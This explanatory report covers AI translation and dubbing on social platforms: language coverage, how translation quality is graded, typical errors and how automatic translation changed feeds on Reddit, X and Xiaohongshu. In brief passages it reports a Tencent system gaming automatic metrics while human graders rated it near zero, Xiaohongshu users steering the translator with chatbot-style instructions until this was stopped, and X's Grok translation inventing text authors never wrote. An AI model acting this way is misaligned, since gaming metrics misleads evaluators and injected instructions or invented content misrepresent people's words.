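YouTube's automatic dubbing grew out of Aloud, a tool that Google's in-house incubator released in 2022. Rijo notes that Aloud could dub only into Spanish and Portuguese, so nobody could use it to be heard in English. By December 2024, YouTube was dubbing videos from English into eight languages and from those eight into English, for channels focused on knowledge and information. It later opened the feature to 80 million creators, according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today.

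In February 2026, YouTube announced in *Unlocking a global audience with auto dubbing* that automatic dubbing was available to everyone, in 27 languages. It also introduced expressive speech, which carries over the original speaker's pitch, intonation and energy. Expressive speech is available in English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. Earlier dubs had been heavily criticized for sounding robotic, according to Slator's *YouTube Rolls Out Multilingual ‘Expressive Speech’ for AI Dubbing*. YouTube (2026) says millions of channels now use automatic dubbing.

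The language table in Google's *Use automatic dubbing* has since grown beyond 27 languages and now lists 28 besides English, counting Chinese once. YouTube can dub all 28 into English, but it can dub English into only 20 of them. The other eight are Chinese, Farsi, Romanian, Swahili, Thai, Turkish, Urdu and Vietnamese. Expressive speech is available from 13 languages into English, but from English into only seven.

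YouTube can dub Turkish videos into English but not English videos into Turkish. A likely reason is that one good English voice system serves speakers of all 28 languages, while dubbing out of English requires a separate voice system for each language. Text models can also translate from more languages than they can translate into.

Many languages are missing from the table altogether, including Bhojpuri, Marathi, Gujarati, Kannada and Nepali. Swahili is the only language of sub-Saharan Africa included, so Hausa, Yoruba and Amharic are missing too. The table also omits Kurdish, Catalan, Basque, Welsh and all Indigenous languages of the Americas, as well as some well-resourced national languages, such as Swedish and Greek. A Kurdish speaker would have to record in Turkish, Arabic or Farsi, just as Sunita uses Hindi. Labelling a Bhojpuri video as Hindi is unlikely to work well, because Google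 warns that a wrong language setting can lead to mistranslated dubs.

YouTube automatically dubs videos on eligible channels unless the creator turns the feature off. It excludes videos that are longer than two hours, have little speech, have copyright claims, or contain speech too fast for a listenable dub. Google also warns that accents, dialects and background noise can cause errors, and that the tool has trouble with proper nouns, idioms and jargon. A repair video may therefore be dubbed poorly, since it has plenty of noise and jargon. Slang is also difficult because YouTube's models are usually catching up with internet language, according to Buddhika Kottahachchi, who leads the product (PPC Land, 2026).

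Creators can hold back a dub, listen to it and read its transcript before publishing, but according to Google's instructions, they cannot edit the dub. Sunita can therefore only publish or delete English that she cannot judge. It would help her to ask Ravi to listen to it first.

### Translated Reels

Meta's dubbing tool copies the creator's own voice. Creators have to turn it on, and can choose to approve each translation before it is published. Viewers see a label reading "Translated with Meta AI" and can switch back to the original. On Facebook, a creator needs at least 1,000 followers, which rules out most newcomers, but on Instagram any public account qualifies in countries where Meta AI is available. According to Rijo, the tool works with at most two speakers, and they must not talk over each other.

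The service started with English and Spanish in August 2025 and added Hindi and Portuguese that October. Meta (2025) has kept a running list of additions since. It began adding Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Marathi and Kannada in January 2026. In June it announced Arabic, Indonesian, French, Thai and Vietnamese for Facebook, and in July French, German, Italian, Japanese and Korean for Instagram. Hutchinson noticed that the head of Instagram counted 14 languages while Meta counted 18. Both counts are consistent with the list, which has 14 languages for Instagram and 18 across both platforms.

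Marathi and Kannada speakers can use dubbing on Reels but not on YouTube, while the reverse is true for Swahili speakers. Neither company offers dubbing for Bhojpuri. It is unclear from Meta's list which of the newer languages can be dubbed into English and which only into a neighbouring language.

### Who has gained an audience?

In December 2025, an average of more than 6 million people a day watched at least ten minutes of automatically dubbed video on YouTube. The figure shows that many people will listen to synthetic voices, but it combines videos dubbed into English with those dubbed from English into other languages, so it doesn't show how many people used dubbing to listen to non-English speakers in English.

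Kottahachchi also said that people watch the dubbed version of a video for about 75 percent as long as others watch the original. He considers this a gain because these viewers could not have followed the video before. That is mostly fair, but PPC Land found complaints from viewers who were given dubs in languages they did not need, so some of the audience is not new. The percentage also does not measure how many people watch, so a video with a million viewers in Hindi and a dozen in English could reach 75 percent.

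Rijo reports two more YouTube figures and notes that no independent party has audited them. In February 2025, the company's chief executive wrote that over 40 percent of watch time on videos with dubbed audio came from people who had chosen a dubbed language. This figure excludes videos without dubs and, again, doesn't separate dubbing into English from dubbing out of it. In a two-year trial of human-recorded soundtracks, creators got more than 25 percent of their watch time from languages other than the video's main one.

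The best-known individual success from that trial was the channel of Jamie Oliver, a British cook, which tripled its views after adding other languages. He already had an English-speaking audience, so his result is evidence for dubbing from English into other languages, while Sunita wants to reach English speakers. His dubbing also used human voices, which cost too much for most people who upload a video every week.

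The largest figure is from Meta, whose *Introducing Creator Assistant, Plus More Languages For AI Translations on Facebook* reports that over half a billion people watch AI-translated videos on Facebook each week. This is not comparable with YouTube's 6 million, because it covers a week instead of a day and Meta gives no minimum viewing time. It also includes people watching translations that involve no English, such as a Spanish reel dubbed into Portuguese.

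Some creators who speak other languages have surely gained an audience in English, given how many languages can now be translated into it, but none of these published figures shows how many. The companies have the data to work out the number. YouTube lets creators filter their statistics by soundtrack, and Instagram breaks down a translated reel's views by language, so Sunita could check how many people had watched her repair video in English.

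## How accurate are the tools, and for which languages?

The best systems now translate from English into many languages about as well as professional translators do, but their output in a few others is close to useless. Translation into English, which people need to reach English-speaking readers, gets much less careful testing. The available figures depend heavily on the grading method.

### Grading a translation

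The most trusted way to measure a translation tool's accuracy is to have bilingual people mark its mistakes. WMT, the field's annual translation contest, does this for well over a dozen systems per language. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the main procedure. A grader highlights each error in a passage, usually a paragraph, labels the error minor or major, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100. For two language pairs, graders also named the type of each error, and a formula converted the errors into penalty points.

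Graders of translations disagree a good deal. For *Hy-MT3*, Tencent had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English, and the standard deviation of the ten scores for each translation averaged about 16 points. When judging which of two translations was better, the average annotator matched the experts' final verdict only 55 percent of the time. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) has graders mark several translations side by side, which should make their standards more consistent, and WMT planned to do the same in 2026.

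Results also depend on the evaluation instructions. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), WMT's scores could not separate seven of eight systems, while a new procedure sorted the same eight into seven levels. Different procedures also ranked the systems differently.

Automatic grading is cheaper. Overlap metrics, the oldest kind, count the words or letter sequences that a translation shares with a human translation, called the reference. Suppose the reference for Sunita's advice is "check the seal first and don't replace the board". A system that drops "don't" and writes "check the seal first and replace the board" shares eight words with the reference and scores 94 percent on a simple count. The version "don't swap the board until you've inspected the seal" gives the right advice but shares only five words, so it scores 56 percent. Real overlap metrics mostly count sequences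 instead of single words, but they have the same weakness.

Learned metrics, such as COMET, are models trained on past human scores to predict the score of a translation. They can give a good paraphrase a high score, but their accuracy is limited by the quality of the human scores they were trained on. The WMT organisers did not trust learned metrics for Bhojpuri and Maasai, so they used an overlap metric instead. Quality estimation software, which works without a reference translation, often has no information about the intended language, so it can fail to detect that a fluent translation is in the wrong one.

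The newest approach is to ask an LLM to list the errors and give a score. In *Hy-MT3*'s comparison on WMT's 2026 data, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash ranked whole systems much as people did, with an agreement of 0.92 out of 1. The overlap metric chrF reached 0.89 and an older version of COMET 0.86. On individual passages, agreement fell to 0.74, 0.60 and 0.61 respectively. Automatic grading is therefore better for choosing a translation system than for checking whether a particular post is translated correctly. The comparison may be unfair to metrics that need a reference translation because, according to EMNLP, the 2026 references are machine translations that people have corrected or software has selected.

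Developers can also train a system to score well on automatic metrics. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that automatic scores might favour systems that produce several translations and keep the one a metric rates highest. A Tencent entry that used automatic metrics as its training signal came first on those scores in nearly every language, including Egyptian Arabic, where human graders gave it 3 out of 100. Systems translating into Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and books, and the metrics did not lower their scores for it.

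### Out of English

The table shows some of the human scores that Kocmi and colleagues report for translation from English. People did not grade the very worst entries, so the last column gives the score of the weakest system they did grade.

| English into | Professional translator | Best system | Weakest system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 1.7 |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 79.8 |
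| Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 | 70.5 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 67.8 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 32.4 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 10.5 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 0.9 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 0.5 |

Each language had its own graders, so comparing scores between rows is risky. Comparisons within a row are safer, and they show that the choice of tool matters a great deal outside the largest languages. The weakest system scored about ten points below the best for Ukrainian and 67 points below for Icelandic. Meta's 202-language model from 2022 scored only 24 for Icelandic.

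The Bhojpuri result suggests that Sunita could read replies in her first language if she used the right tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro, already an old LLM, scored higher than the professional translator, and the four graders agreed closely. In the same test, an online translation service scored 67, and the Tencent entry that had done so well on automatic scores elsewhere scored 1.7.

The scores for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, are much harder to interpret. The organisers call the machine translations largely unusable, partly because the systems often wrote Swahili instead. But the human translation also scored below 10, and the graders barely agreed with one another. The human translation or the grading was probably flawed, so the scores don't show how far the systems fall short of a competent Maasai translator.

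Translations into smaller South Asian languages had a similar problem, with neighbouring languages mixed in. A language detector flagged six systems for Marathi and six for Kannada because more than a tenth of their output seemed to be in another language. Some of the Marathi translations were mostly Hindi, and many of the Kannada ones contained the script used for Hindi. Marathi speakers could follow the mostly Hindi translations only if they knew Hindi.

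A system that beats a professional translator can still make errors. Tom Kocmi, who also helps run WMT, and his colleagues at Cohere had people grade one strong system's translations into nine widely spoken languages. On WMT's 2026 texts, 24 percent of passages contained at least one major error. The rate was 37 percent into German, 29 percent into Japanese and 12 percent into Italian. On the contest's easier 2024 texts, the average was 16 percent. Cohere's newest model does better than that system, but a reader of a long thread is still likely to find several serious mistakes.

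Both findings can be true because professional translators make mistakes too. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* reports that machine translations now beat the human reference on measures of accuracy. WMT's human translations are done by professionals, but they are not necessarily checked repeatedly, as a legal document or published novel would be. A strict standard is also hard for anyone to meet. *Pterodactyl* (2026), which describes an automatic grading system, counts a passage as error-free only if its human score is at least 85 and it has no marked errors.

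Google Translate, the tool most people use, may not be the best one. In Cohere's tests on the 2026 texts, an OpenAI model gave Google Translate a score of 68 and Cohere's own model 84. On an older, easier set of texts, scored with a learned metric, both got about 81. The first result is more relevant to difficult writing, though it comes from a competitor of Google.

### Into English

None of the 31 language pairs in WMT's 2025 contest had English as the target. The EMNLP task description for 2026 lists 23 directions, and none are into English. The most careful public grading therefore covers translations that non-English speakers would read, but not translations of their own writing into English.

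Automatic scores suggest that translation between English and smaller languages has improved quickly. *Hy-MT3* reports scores for 64 lower-resource languages, combining translation into and out of English. Tencent's previous model averaged 68 out of 100 on these languages, and its new one averages 93, close to the 95 it gets on larger languages. On the smaller languages, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 95 and Microsoft's translation service scores 79.

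These numbers probably overstate how well the systems would translate writing like Sunita's. The test sentences come from FLORES-200, a collection that translators made by taking English sentences from Wikimedia sites and translating them into about 200 languages. When a system translates the Hindi version back into English, it is working from tidy Hindi that began as English. Sunita would write about a pump directly in Hindi, and not in the style of an encyclopedia.

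The judges may also be unreliable. *Hy-MT3*'s main scores come from two LLMs. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, was also a system under test and had the highest average score. When a different LLM judged, Claude came first. LLM judges are also likely to be weakest in the languages where people most need an independent check. When Kocmi and colleagues at Cohere trained their model to score well with an LLM judge, its translations got worse in a few low-resource languages, which they attributed to the judge's weakness in those languages.

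Benchmarks also tend to use languages that make LLMs look better at low-resource translation than they are, according to a warning in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*. Tencent's score on WMT's 2026 texts, for example, leaves out Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, three of the smallest languages in the contest. Northern Sámi is an Indigenous language of northern Europe, but neither year's main contest included an Indigenous language of the Americas, so Quechua speakers have even less evidence of how well the tools handle their language.

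Translation into English may be better than the combined averages imply, because models are trained on far more English than any other language. Meta's 1,600-language system could translate from about 400 more languages than it could translate into. Nobody has yet used human graders to show how large the difference is on ordinary posts.

### Posts and slang

News articles used to be the standard test, and people often assume that social media is harder. The 2025 contest gives little support for this. Averaging the best system's human score for translation from English into eleven languages gives 89 for social media threads, 88 for news and 95 for a piece of fan fiction. (The average leaves out Maasai, and also Korean, which graders marked in penalty points.)

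The organisers deliberately made the news texts harder by using opinion pieces. The social posts came from Mastodon, a network of independently run servers. The organisers removed spam and chose threads by hand, and systems could also use a screenshot of each conversation. A platform, by contrast, translates everything, including a two-word reply to a photo that it has not processed. Separate tests in the same contest found that even the best systems still struggled with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender.

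Machine translations of ordinary posts are now typically good, though many still contain a mistake. On Tencent's 5,000 real-world samples, LLM judges found at least one mistranslation in 32 percent of the new model's outputs, down from 56 percent for the previous model, but rated only 2 percent poor overall. Everyday and social texts scored slightly lower than technology and law texts, by less than three points.

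A translation of slang can keep the facts but lose the tone. In one sample, a Chinese post boasted about the "hardcore" shooting of a street basketball player nicknamed Elbow Sister and ended by asking who could handle such accuracy. The older Tencent model dropped "hardcore" and turned the question into a statement that nobody could match her. An English reader of that translation would learn that she shoots well but might not see why someone had posted about it. The newer model kept both "hardcore" and the question.

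### Speech and accents

Speech was the hardest material in the 2025 contest. The same average over eleven languages was 83 for clips from YouTube videos, five or six points below news and social posts, and the organisers blame errors in automatic transcripts for the lower score. The speech was in English, which recognisers handle best, but the organisers' recogniser still sometimes invented text or left out punctuation, and they had to switch to an older version for those clips. On Japanese, the recogniser almost never produced punctuation.

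Developers usually measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. For languages that do not separate words with spaces, they count characters instead. Both measures treat every mistake alike, so missing "um" counts as much as missing "not".

The tools now cover far more languages than they used to. Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) presents a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages and reports a character error rate below 10 percent for 78 percent of them. For hundreds of others, the rate is 10 percent or higher. Ten percent is also a loose standard, since one wrong character in ten can make a large share of the words wrong.

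A tool's average accuracy in a language can hide large differences between speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke, Nam and colleagues tested systems from five large companies on interviews with Americans. The systems got 35 percent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 percent for white speakers. The researchers traced the gap mainly to how the systems handled pronunciation, probably because the systems had learned from too little speech by Black Americans. Those systems are long out of date, so the rates no longer apply, but the same problem could affect any accent that is rare in the training recordings. Tools might therefore make more errors with Ravi's English than with an American's, and with Sunita's Hindi than with a Delhi newsreader's.

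Dubbing quality is also difficult to measure because a dub that scores well as a transcript may still be hard to follow as speech. Haq, Castilho and Graham, in the same conference proceedings, had people judge translations by ear instead of on the page, and this sometimes revealed differences between systems that written judgments had missed.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose Sunita's mother explains the pump fault aloud in Bhojpuri. One program transcribes her speech, a second translates the Bhojpuri into Hindi, and a third translates the Hindi into English. Assume, purely for illustration, that a sentence keeps its meaning 90 percent of the time in transcription, 85 percent in the first translation and 90 percent in the second. If errors at the three steps are independent, the share of sentences that reach English intact is:

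0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.69

If Sunita's explanation has ten sentences, the chance that all ten come through correctly is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2 percent. If she typed them in Hindi and translated them once, with 90 percent accuracy per sentence, the chance would be 0.90¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

The independence assumption is doubtful, because a long sentence full of jargon is hard for every program in the chain. With the same three rates, the share of intact sentences could range from 65 percent, if no sentence had two errors, to 85 percent, if the errors always fell on the same sentences. The simple product is therefore a reasonable guess for a single sentence.

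Multiplying average success rates can give a badly wrong estimate for a whole recording, since all ten sentences share one speaker, one dialect and one background noise. Suppose half of all recordings are easy, with success rates of 98, 97 and 98 percent, and the other half are hard, with rates of 82, 73 and 82 percent. The averages are still 90, 85 and 90 percent, but all ten sentences now come through intact in about half of the easy recordings and almost none of the hard ones. The overall chance is therefore near 25 percent instead of 2. The tools would work quite well for some people and almost never for others, so an average accuracy figure would not describe either group.

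Programs can also correct one another's mistakes. If a transcript mentions a water "shortage" behind a seal, a translation program may correct the word to "moisture". Tencent trained its model to do something similar with text extracted from images, which often contains misread characters. But these corrections are guesses based on what people usually say, so they can replace an unusual detail that was correct with a common one that is false.

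### What kind of mistake?

Graders can call anything from an unreadable sentence to a single wrong name a "major error", but the two affect a discussion very differently.

Clumsy wording usually does the least harm. "This controller is cutting only when air is wet" is awkward, but an interested reader can work out what it means. The harm is to the writer, who may seem less competent than he is.

A single mistranslated name can change what a whole post is about. In one of *Hy-MT3*'s examples, the older model translated the personal name Xia Yuyu as ordinary words, so the sentence said that "the summer rains" had touched countless Chinese people. Unseen Japan reports that X, which uses the AI model Grok for its translations, sometimes shows the surname Takaichi as "Takai". In a case that drew wide attention, the North American account of the game *Fate/Grand Order* mentioned the visual novel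 *Witch on the Holy Night* in a post, and X's translation replaced the title with that of an unrelated series, *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*. Both titles are about magic and begin with similar words in Japanese, which may explain the error.

In July 2025, the office of Siddaramaiah, then the chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted in Kannada that he had paid his last respects to the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta's software automatically translated the post into English as saying that Siddaramaiah himself had "passed away yesterday". Kannada puts descriptions before the noun they describe, so the words for "who died yesterday" came after his name and before hers, and the software probably attached them to his name instead of hers. Siddaramaiah asked Meta to suspend automatic translation from Kannada until it was reliable. Meta apologised and said it had fixed the problem. He could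 correct the record within hours because he was famous and had staff who read English, advantages an ordinary user would not have.

Reversing a sentence's meaning can be the most dangerous translation error in practical advice. "Replace the board" and "don't replace the board" differ by one word, and someone who follows the wrong version buys a board they didn't need. In an argument, dropping a "not" makes the writer appear to hold the opposite view, and readers who see her later posts may think she contradicts herself.

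A translation can lose irony even when every word is right. Suppose a Hindi speaker's controller fails for the third time and they post *wah, kya controller hai*. "Wow, what a controller" is a faithful translation. Hindi readers who know about the first two failures will hear a complaint, but an English reader who sees only that post may take it as a recommendation. A grader who checks only that sentence would find no error. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (He, 2026), a study of the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, cites earlier research in which the platform's built-in translator had trouble with humour, memes and metaphor.

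When a translation tool invents content, it attributes to people things they never said. On 1 July 2026, Yuu Kamiya, who writes the Japanese novel series *No Game No Life*, complained that X's translation "arbitrarily paraphrases and displays things that were never written". He speaks Japanese and Brazilian Portuguese, so he could compare versions. His post received about 84,000 likes, which shows that the complaint resonated with many people but not how often the problem occurs. With reader-side translation, authors normally see only the original, so they may first learn of an error from an angry reply to a sentence they have never seen.

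### Why fluent errors get past readers

Readers know to be careful with an ungrammatical translation, but fluent English gives them no such warning. Fluency depends mainly on the model's command of English and much less on how accurately it interprets the original. A model that cannot interpret a Japanese title will still produce a grammatical sentence, possibly with the wrong title in it.

The software also chooses words that are likely in the context, and readers judge a translation largely by whether it makes sense there, so the errors it makes this way tend to seem right to them. "The summer rains" is odd enough that a reader might question it, but nobody would have noticed if the software had chosen a different common name.

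Readers may not be looking for mistakes. Unseen Japan argues that the old "Translate post" button reminded people that they were reading a machine translation, and that many stopped thinking about this once X began translating posts automatically. Even people who can compare a translation with the original can misjudge it. A researcher who rechecked part of WMT's grading for Serbian found that bilingual graders had left obviously wrong words unmarked and had marked correct passages as errors.

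People who test a translation tool often test it on the wrong things. A tool that can explain an obscure abbreviation may still drop the "don't" from a sentence about a circuit board. A study by He examined 6,723 comments from the days after Xiaohongshu introduced its translation feature in January 2025. Users who tried it out mostly gave it slang, abbreviations and coded messages, and were delighted when it decoded them. Few tried ordinary sentences, and He warns that this could lead people to accept translations uncritically.

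## What happened when social platforms began to translate posts automatically?

Social platforms have long put a "translate" button under foreign posts, but most users ignore it, according to *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026), a paper that proposes new platform designs. Since 2024, several platforms have moved to automatic translation or something close to it. Reddit mainly shows translated English threads to people who read other languages. X also puts translated foreign posts in English speakers' feeds, and Threads has begun testing this. These features have clearly changed what people see, but it is much less clear whether they have led to more conversation across languages, because the platforms publish almost nothing about it.

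### English threads in French and Portuguese

Reddit hosts more than 100,000 active forums. In 2024 it tested machine translation in France, declared the test a success and announced that it would extend the feature to more than 35 countries, according to Slator's *Reddit Expands AI Translation* (2024). A reader in Brazil can tap an icon once to see the whole feed, including comments, in Portuguese. Reddit labels translated posts and lets readers see the original.

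Readers can also reply in their own language. If a Brazilian comments in Portuguese in an English-language community, Reddit translates the comment into English for the other members. On a forum that worked this way, Sunita could write her fault report in Hindi, and a moderator would have little reason to delete it.

Reddit also planned to have search engines index the translated pages, which could help people find discussions. If the pump thread had a Hindi copy, Sunita could find it by searching in Hindi, provided the translation conveyed what the members' nickname for the fault meant.

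Still, Reddit's main aim was to give people in other countries more to read. Steve Huffman, its chief executive, called translation one of the best opportunities the company had seen to "rapidly grow the content base outside of English". A new Portuguese forum has few posts, so few people visit or write. Translation immediately fills it with years of English threads. This plan can succeed even if English speakers never read what Brazilians post.

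### How much of Reddit's growth came from translation?

Reddit's audience outside the US passed 45 million daily visitors in the second quarter of 2024, up 44 percent from a year earlier. PPC Land reported that it had reached 64.4 million by the third quarter of 2025, up 31 percent from a year earlier, while the US audience grew 7 percent.

Reddit had 130.3 million daily visitors worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, 12 percent more than a year earlier, while the number in the US fell slightly, according to *A San Francisco message board pulled in $895 million in three months* (Rojas, 2026). If the US number is still close to the 52 million implied by the 2025 figures, about 79 million people now visit each day from other countries, roughly a fifth more than a year earlier.

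On an earnings call, Reddit (2025) described translation, by then available in 30 languages, as "a major driver of top-of-funnel growth outside the U.S.", meaning growth in new arrivals, whether or not they stay. Translation probably did bring in many of them, but the number is hard to estimate for several reasons.

Reddit's audience outside the US was growing about as fast before translation expanded from one language to 30. It gained about 14 million daily visitors in the year to mid-2024, when Reddit was translating only for France and for only part of the year. It gained about 15 million in the year to the third quarter of 2025 and, by the estimate above, about 14 million in the year after that. Growth might have slowed without translation, however.

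Search engines also have a large influence on Reddit's audience. PPC Land noted that Google had favoured Reddit's pages throughout 2024 and 2025, and in the third quarter of 2025 the number of visitors without an account grew faster than the number with one. *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026) reports that referrals from search fell by more than a million a week in October 2026, and that Reddit warned its daily audience could shrink by a low-double-digit percentage by the end of the year. A fall of 11 percent would be about 14 million people, as many as Reddit gained worldwide in the past year. The effects of translation and search are hard to separate, because a French copy of an English thread attracts new visitors mainly when a search engine shows it to them.

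Reddit also invested in local communities. Its Brazilian audience grew by nearly 80 percent in the year to early 2025, which EMARKETER's *Reddit's global playbook pays off with localized growth strategy* attributes to both translation and local forums, such as one about football. Two Brazilian communities doubled in size in one quarter. Brazilians who discuss football in Portuguese add to Reddit's audience but don't take part in English-language discussion by doing so. The category "outside the US" also includes Britain, Canada and Australia, where most people don't need translation.

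Huffman publicly argued for the French test by saying that France had grown faster than the US. A better test would give translation to a random half of the visitors in one country and compare how often each half returned and posted.

### English speakers on a Chinese platform

In January 2025, when the US seemed about to ban TikTok, more than three million English-speaking users moved to Xiaohongshu, a Chinese app for posts about topics such as fashion, food and travel. By 13 January, it was the most downloaded app in Apple's US store. Xiaohongshu introduced its translation feature only on 18 January, so translation did not cause the influx. People came because they wanted an alternative to TikTok, and the company then hurried to help the English-speaking newcomers and its existing users understand one another.

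The study by He of users' reactions drew on 11 official posts announcing the feature. Ten days after the launch, the researcher collected up to 300 top comments under each post, plus their replies. Two LLMs then sorted the comments into opinions, tests of the translator and everything else, and marked each opinion as positive, neutral or negative. The study kept the 4,519 comments that both models labelled the same way, about two thirds of the total. A person checked a tenth of those and mostly agreed with the labels (a kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

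Of the 3,045 opinions, 78 percent were positive and 18 percent negative. People liked the translation of posts and comments best, with 81 percent positive. Translation of direct messages did worst, at 58 percent positive and 38 percent negative. The most common complaint was that the feature did not work or did not appear. (Some users found that they could give the translator instructions as if it were a chatbot, until the platform put a stop to it.)

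The result for direct messages is interesting because private chat is the closest of these uses to a real exchange. But it rests on only 144 opinions, and the study attributes it to the app's design. A "translate" option was visible under posts, but in a chat users had to press and hold a message to find it.

The 78 percent is probably too high. People who comment under a company's own announcement are not a representative sample of its users, and the platform's ranking determined which of their comments came first. Excluding comments that the models classified differently may also have removed many sarcastic ones. In any case, the study measured opinions of a new feature in its first days, and many of the commenters may never have used it to talk to a foreigner.

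### Japanese posts in American feeds

X had already switched its "Translate post" button from Google Translate to the AI model Grok. Social Media Today reported that early users complained that the translation now replaced the original post instead of appearing below it. The report relied on Grok's summary of the complaints.

In late March 2026, X began translating posts automatically. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that only users in the US had the feature at first, while Unseen Japan reports that people in Japan also started seeing foreign posts in Japanese. On 7 April, X extended the feature worldwide. Its head of product, Nikita Bier, told users to "post in your own language" and make their country the next big trend, The Asia Business Daily reported in *Rebuilding the Tower of Babel*. PiunikaWeb found that readers could turn translation off, but only one language at a time.

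American users suddenly saw their feeds fill with Japanese posts. The best known, posted on 26 March, was a manga artist's story about American soldiers thrilled by the bacon at a barbecue restaurant in Sasebo. It drew about 24 million views and 82,000 likes, and former US service members replied with their own memories. Masahiko Shoji, a media sociologist, cited it as an example of the good that automatic translation can do. Before the change, the post would probably have led only to a small conversation in Japanese.

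The story had fewer than 24 million foreign readers, because X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen and the total includes people in Japan. Its reach was still extraordinary for a casual anecdote in Japanese. The manga artist did not have to translate it or even want an American audience.

Threads, Meta's text-based platform, began a more limited test in December 2026. It automatically translates Chinese, Japanese and Korean posts into English for people in the US, according to *Threads tests automatic post translations* (Hutchinson, 2026). The announced test doesn't cover translation from English, so a Korean author's posts may now reach Americans without either side doing anything, but the author still has to tap "translate" to read an American's reply in Korean. Some users worry that inaccurate translations will confuse conversations. In June, Threads also said it was working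 on translation for live chats, where people have less time to sort out a misunderstanding.

### How a feed chooses foreign posts

A translated post still has to appear in someone's feed. Platforms have far more posts than anyone can read, so they use software to rank them. The software typically predicts how likely each reader is to like, answer or share a post, and puts the posts with the highest predictions at the top.

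Translation changes the software's predictions of who will respond to a post, even if the ranking rules stay the same. When an English speaker scrolls past a post in Hindi, the software shows that person fewer Hindi posts. If the post appears in English, some readers respond, the predictions rise, and the software shows the post to more people.

X also seems to have promoted foreign posts deliberately. Its owner, Elon Musk, wrote on 29 March that Grok's automatic translation and recommendation of posts from other languages was starting to work, according to *La traduction par IA, nouvel eldorado des radicalités en ligne* (Mendès France, 2026). Know Your Meme, a site that documents internet trends, attributed the Japanese surge to translation combined with changes to the recommendation algorithm, in a summary carried by Ground News' *Japanese-American X / Twitter Crossover*. So the surge does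 not show what translation alone would have done.

Suppose Sunita posts about her pump repair on X in Hindi. Perhaps one English-speaking user in 100,000 owns the same pump controller. Ranking software that could find those owners would help her more than any improvement in translation. Software that looks for posts with wide appeal would show people posts about soldiers and bacon instead of hers.

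Anger also gets responses, which can distort the picture that foreigners get of a country. Say that 1 percent of the posts in some language are hostile to foreigners, that each draws ten times as many reactions as an ordinary post, and that the platform shows posts abroad in proportion to reactions. Hostile posts would then make up about 9 percent of what foreign readers see:

(1 × 10) ÷ (1 × 10 + 99 × 1) ≈ 0.09

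These numbers are invented, but they fit a complaint by Kanon Aoki, a Japanese YouTuber and former television presenter. She argues that a small, vocal minority writes the xenophobic posts that now reach readers around the world, and that those readers may conclude all Japanese people think this way.

The most detailed account of who has gained an audience concerns France. Mendès France, who writes a newsletter about extremism, traces the case of Brivael Le Pogam, the head of an AI company, whom *Le Monde* counts among the online far right. Le Pogam was posting in French when Musk began replying to him. On 9 October, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, who posts only in Spanish, shared a long text by Le Pogam, in French, about abolishing public broadcasting. Later that month, Le Pogam said he had gained 40,000 followers in two weeks, and that stories by French influencers like him owed much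 of their success abroad to X's translation.

The follower count is Le Pogam's own figure, and Le Pogam studies extremists, so would naturally find examples among them. French cooks and physicists may also have gained foreign readers without anyone writing about it. But the case shows how much attention from one powerful account can matter, and most people who post in French will never get a reply from the platform's owner.

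### Posts meant for people at home

Before platforms began to translate posts automatically, hardly any foreigners read public posts in Japanese, though anyone could copy one into a translator. People wrote for readers they could expect to know the local news, politicians and tone, and often the author as well.

If Sunita, a technician, complains in Hindi that a brand of controller is rubbish, her regular readers know that she repairs that brand every week and still recommends it to customers. A stranger in Ohio who reads the translation sees only that she is condemning a product. Even if the translation is perfect, Sunita may spend her evening answering people who have misunderstood her.

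The controls that X announced in April let readers decide what to see translated, but they don't help an author who would prefer a local audience. She could make her account private, but then Hindi speakers who don't follow her wouldn't see her posts. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* suggests letting readers opt in to automatic translation and set rules for each language. This would reduce the number of accidental readers, and the rest would know they had asked for a translation.

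There is a case for exposing hostile posts, which were real and public, because the people they insult have an interest in knowing about them. Adeyinka (2026), in the Nigerian opinion article *Did Elon Musk Unite or Divide The World With Translated Twitter Posts*, accepts that learning what other peoples believe about one's own may be useful, but blames these discoveries for "diaspora wars" that have damaged relations between communities. Adeyinka also argues that bigots have become bolder because they know their targets will understand them. If that is right, translation has changed what some people write as well as who reads it. Adeyinka credits translation with clearing up old stereotypes too, but gives no figures for either effect.

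### Reading, replying and keeping in touch

Platforms have published the most about exposure, or how many people see something. Reddit reports its daily visitors, and X displays a view count on each post. But these numbers are too broad to isolate the effect of translation, because Reddit's count includes people who read only in their own language and X's does not separate readers by country.

There is much less information about replies. The veterans' answers to the manga artist and Musk's replies to French users show that translated posts can start conversations. On 1 August, Alice Cordier, who leads the French identitarian group Némésis, complained in French that X had suspended several Catholic accounts. Musk answered "Checking", and within an hour the accounts were back, according to Mendès France. That exchange had a practical result, but Musk has far more power over X than other users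 do. Nobody has published a count of how many ordinary posts get an answer from a speaker of another language, or how many of those answers lead to a second one.

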